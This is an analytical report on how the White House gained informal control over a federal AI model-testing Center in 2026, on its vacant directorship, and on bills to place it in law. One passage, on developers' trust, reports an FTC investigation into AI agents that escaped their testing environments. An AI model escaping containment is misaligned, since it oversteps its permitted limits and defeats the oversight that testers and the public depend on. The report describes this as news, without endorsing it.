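On Sunday 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Stan names three other leaders, also from outside the Commerce Department: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel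 office.

The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In June, Axios described Wiles as not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, although she had helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

Trump assigned the Force to deal with the public and industry. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies as the groups it is to reach out to. The list does not include model testing. Stan adds that the Force has no basis in law and no budget, so it has no formal power over the Center. Its influence comes from its members' other jobs. Kupor's office, for example, oversees federal hiring. Clayton leads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" under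 the June executive order.

Trump had also asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed it. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign. Stan reports that the text fits on one page and contains no penalties or timeline. By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press article on ABC News.

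The Center would be an obvious choice for this work because it already tests models for several signatories. But its testing agreements and the accord do not cover exactly the same companies. Microsoft has an agreement with the Center but did not sign the accord. Meta signed the accord, but in June the administration was still pressing the company to submit its models for testing.

### The plan to move three officials

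The Information's report of 12 October was mainly about a further step, a plan to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the administration was planning the move because problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the Center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment, and nobody disclosed the names of the three officials.

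This is hard to reconcile with the Commerce official's account. If Kratsios and Cairncross had been managing the Center since April, coordination should have improved. Perhaps they never seriously took up the invitation, or perhaps the staff still answered to Commerce in practice. Both sources also had interests to protect. The Commerce official made the White House's involvement sound like Lutnick's idea, and the White House official blamed Commerce for the trouble.

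The Center has only six small teams, so three people could be a large share of its management. Agencies often lend employees to the White House on a "detail", which leaves them on the agency's payroll. If the three moved this way, Raman would formally remain their superior while Kratsios and Cairncross gave them their daily instructions. A permanent transfer would take them out of his organisation.

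There is no public confirmation that the move happened. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the Center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the "ongoing conversations" and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The article's headline, that staff "are reporting to the White House", was firmer than its text. The article mentions one unnamed office, whereas The Information had mentioned two officials from different offices.

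An informal reporting line would make sense as a first stage of the October plan or a looser substitute for it. People who had formally moved to the White House would not need to report to it informally, so the transfer had probably not happened by early November, at least not for all of the Center's leaders.

On 23 November, Matishak (2026) reported in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* that Cairncross, one of the two intended supervisors, had left and that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had become acting National Cyber Director the week before. According to a White House official, Trump had since decided to nominate her for the permanent post because of the support she received. Clayton was to fill in until the Senate confirmed her.

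If the reporting line belongs to Cairncross's old office, Clayton inherited Cairncross's share of the supervision and will pass it on to Davies. If it depended on Cairncross himself, Kratsios now supervises the Center alone. In the first case, the head of the intelligence community would temporarily help supervise the Center, which might make it easier for the Center to take part in classified testing but is unlikely to lead to more publication. Clayton also has two larger jobs, so Kratsios may do most of the supervising in either case.

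### What authority Raman kept

The evidence for these changes varies a good deal in quality.

| Date in 2026 | Reported change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About April | Lutnick invites Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the Center jointly | One unnamed Commerce official, in The Information, relayed by Reuters |
| 29 September | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence", and the Center gets a new name | Public order and NIST's web pages |
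| 4 October | Clayton becomes leader of the Super Intelligence Force | Trump's public announcement |
| 12 October | Plan to move three officials to the White House | One unnamed White House official, in The Information, relayed by Reuters |
| By 8 November | Center officials receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, in the Associated Press article on ABC News |
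| Mid-November | Cairncross leaves, and Clayton is to fill in until the Senate confirms Davies | Matishak, with a statement by Clayton and an unnamed White House official |

Every claim about White House control over the Center itself relies on anonymous sources. The public documents and announcements concern the name and the Force, neither of which affected Raman's authority. The anonymous sources came from the White House, the Commerce Department and outside the government, and had different interests, but they all described a shift in the same direction. That makes the shift credible, even though each detail comes from one or two people.

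Raman's formal authority over the Center's staff did not change. Kratsios and Cairncross, as presidential advisers, had no legal authority to command Commerce employees, as far as is known. They hardly needed it, because Lutnick was Raman's superior and could tell him to follow their wishes, and the President could tell Lutnick to do so. If the Washington Post's sources were right about Burns, White House officials had already made the department reverse a decision about the Center within a week.

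Raman probably kept control of the work that interested the White House least, such as measurement methods and draft guidelines. The White House had far more reason to involve itself in tests of unreleased American models and in what happened to the results. This is an inference from the administration's interests, since neither Raman nor Lutnick appears to have said publicly how the work was divided.

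### The argument about independence

The Center was never legally independent, although the Associated Press describes it as "an independent division of the Commerce Department". No law protected it, and the Secretary who appointed its director could also replace him. But the people who tested the models were at a distance from the companies and the politics, because they worked in an agency with a reputation for neutral measurement and other officials dealt with both. Even an informal reporting line to the White House reduces that distance.

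Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement might politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons. They feared that the Center's findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages work on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would make policy in the public interest.

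The critics' fear that officials could soften findings for a company they favour is reasonable, but officials could also press for harsh findings against a company they dislike. The administration spent much of 2026 in conflict with Anthropic, and Burns reportedly lost the directorship because he had worked there. There is no public evidence that officials have influenced findings in either direction, but the Center keeps most of its evaluations private, so outsiders would have trouble noticing.

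Developers' trust is also at stake, because they submit unreleased models voluntarily, on the understanding that the results stay confidential. Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, has opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, according to Stan. OpenAI and Anthropic both have testing agreements with the Center. Nothing suggests that the Center's test results have been passed through the White House to an investigator, but companies could share less if they suspected that this might happen.

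Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the President could give the Center more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The point about prominence is strong. By the summer the main decisions about frontier models were being made elsewhere, and the June executive order did not name the Center. Reuters does say, however, that the Center plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Test results are more useful to people who receive them before making decisions, and direct contact with Kratsios might ensure that they do.

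The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the Center's budget and the Force has no budget of its own to share. The Center also had support in the White House well before October. At a House hearing on 14 January, Kratsios said that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Ten months later, the Associated Press still put the Center's budget at $10 million a year.

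Neither side says much about expertise. The Federal News Network opinion piece *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls on the government to start rebuilding its knowledge of AI now. Moving three experienced people from one office to another doesn't add to that knowledge, and it could weaken the teams that run the tests.

The Center could gain much of the prominence while keeping its independence from the White House. Its staff could brief the White House as soon as they had results, but still make the final decisions on test methods and the text of their findings. It is not publicly known whether the informal arrangement works this way.

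### No permanent director by early December

As of 5 December 2026, the Commerce Department did not appear to have named a permanent director. In the latest clear report, on 8 November, the Associated Press wrote that the Center had been without a permanent leader since Fall resigned and that the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director.

In July, Commerce officials expected to name someone "in the coming weeks", Bennet and Quartz reported. By 5 December, 138 days after Fall resigned, Raman had run the Center for longer than Fall had.

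The names of the candidates Raman was reviewing in July do not appear to have become public, and the department has not explained the delay. A candidate probably has to satisfy both the department and the White House, which could not agree on Burns. People from Anthropic are presumably excluded, and the way Burns lost the job may have discouraged others.

The post also became less attractive in October. A new director would take over a small budget, and the Center's most senior staff might report to someone else. The administration may also have wanted to decide where the Center's leadership belonged before choosing a leader. That would explain the delay in October and November quite well, but not the delay in August and September, when the promised weeks had already passed.

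Representative Khanna used the word "nominated" for filling the vacancy. In the US government, that usually means the President sends a name to the Senate, which then votes. Davies, for example, needs the Senate's approval to become National Cyber Director. Clayton is to do the job in the meantime, probably because the Vacancies Act generally prevents a nominee from serving in the same office in an acting capacity unless she was already its first assistant.

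The Center's director almost certainly needs no Senate vote, so "appointed" or "named" is more accurate than "confirmed". The department could choose someone on any day, and that person could start work at once. There would be no hearing at which senators could ask about the White House's role. The public also cannot follow the search through Senate records, and the announcement may be modest, as in April, when a NIST spokesperson confirmed Fall's appointment to MeriTalk in an email.

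### Bills to put the Center into law

Congress could settle some of these questions by giving the Center a legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has long called for this, was behind two proposals in June 2026.

His AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, got further than the other. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none. The bill would establish the Center at NIST under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he would support a higher figure. Congress would still have to provide the money each year in a separate law.

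The bill keeps testing voluntary. The House Science Committee says in its summary that the bill would strengthen voluntary collaboration between government and industry on security risks, testing and standards.

A draft dated 16 June, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether to transfer the Center to an agency of the department or make it a separate agency, and recommend what further powers and money it should have. He would have to send any study to the responsible House and Senate committees within 30 days. If the Center became a separate agency, its director would presumably report directly to the Secretary instead of the head of NIST. That would raise the Center's rank but would not make it more independent of the White House.

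Obernolte's other proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was much broader. He wrote the discussion draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the Center's director, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). This would write the existing practice into law, so there would still be no nomination. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, as the article's title indicates. That idea is much more divisive than funding a testing centre, which may be why the narrower bill moved first.

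The two proposals differ most on money. FedScoop reported that the discussion draft would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Obernolte has said that the Center probably needs close to that amount, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By his estimate, the bill the committee approved would cover about a fifth of what the Center needs. It would double the Center's present budget but leave it with roughly a quarter of what its British counterpart receives.

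In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3952 on 26 February with Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the bill would authorise the Center at NIST to promote voluntary standards and create AI test sites with the national laboratories. The same committee had approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, as MeriTalk noted. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would establish the Center through the director of NIST if Congress provided the money, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

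A law that placed the Center at NIST would make it harder to move the organisation to the White House, because the administration would first need Congress to change the law. It could not stop White House officials from contacting the staff directly. A director appointed by the Secretary would not have secure tenure either, since the official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them unless Congress has provided otherwise. A legal duty to publish test results would protect the findings more directly.

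None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December, and none is known to have gone further than the committee vote in June. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse then, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The change of majority need not hurt the idea itself. Every member who voted on H.R. 9363 in committee supported it, and S. 3952 has two sponsors from each party. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to chair the committee. Before Raman's confirmation, she asked him in writing to commit to a permanent director for the Center, and he declined. As chair, she could call him back to explain why the Center still had no permanent director and who had been giving it instructions.
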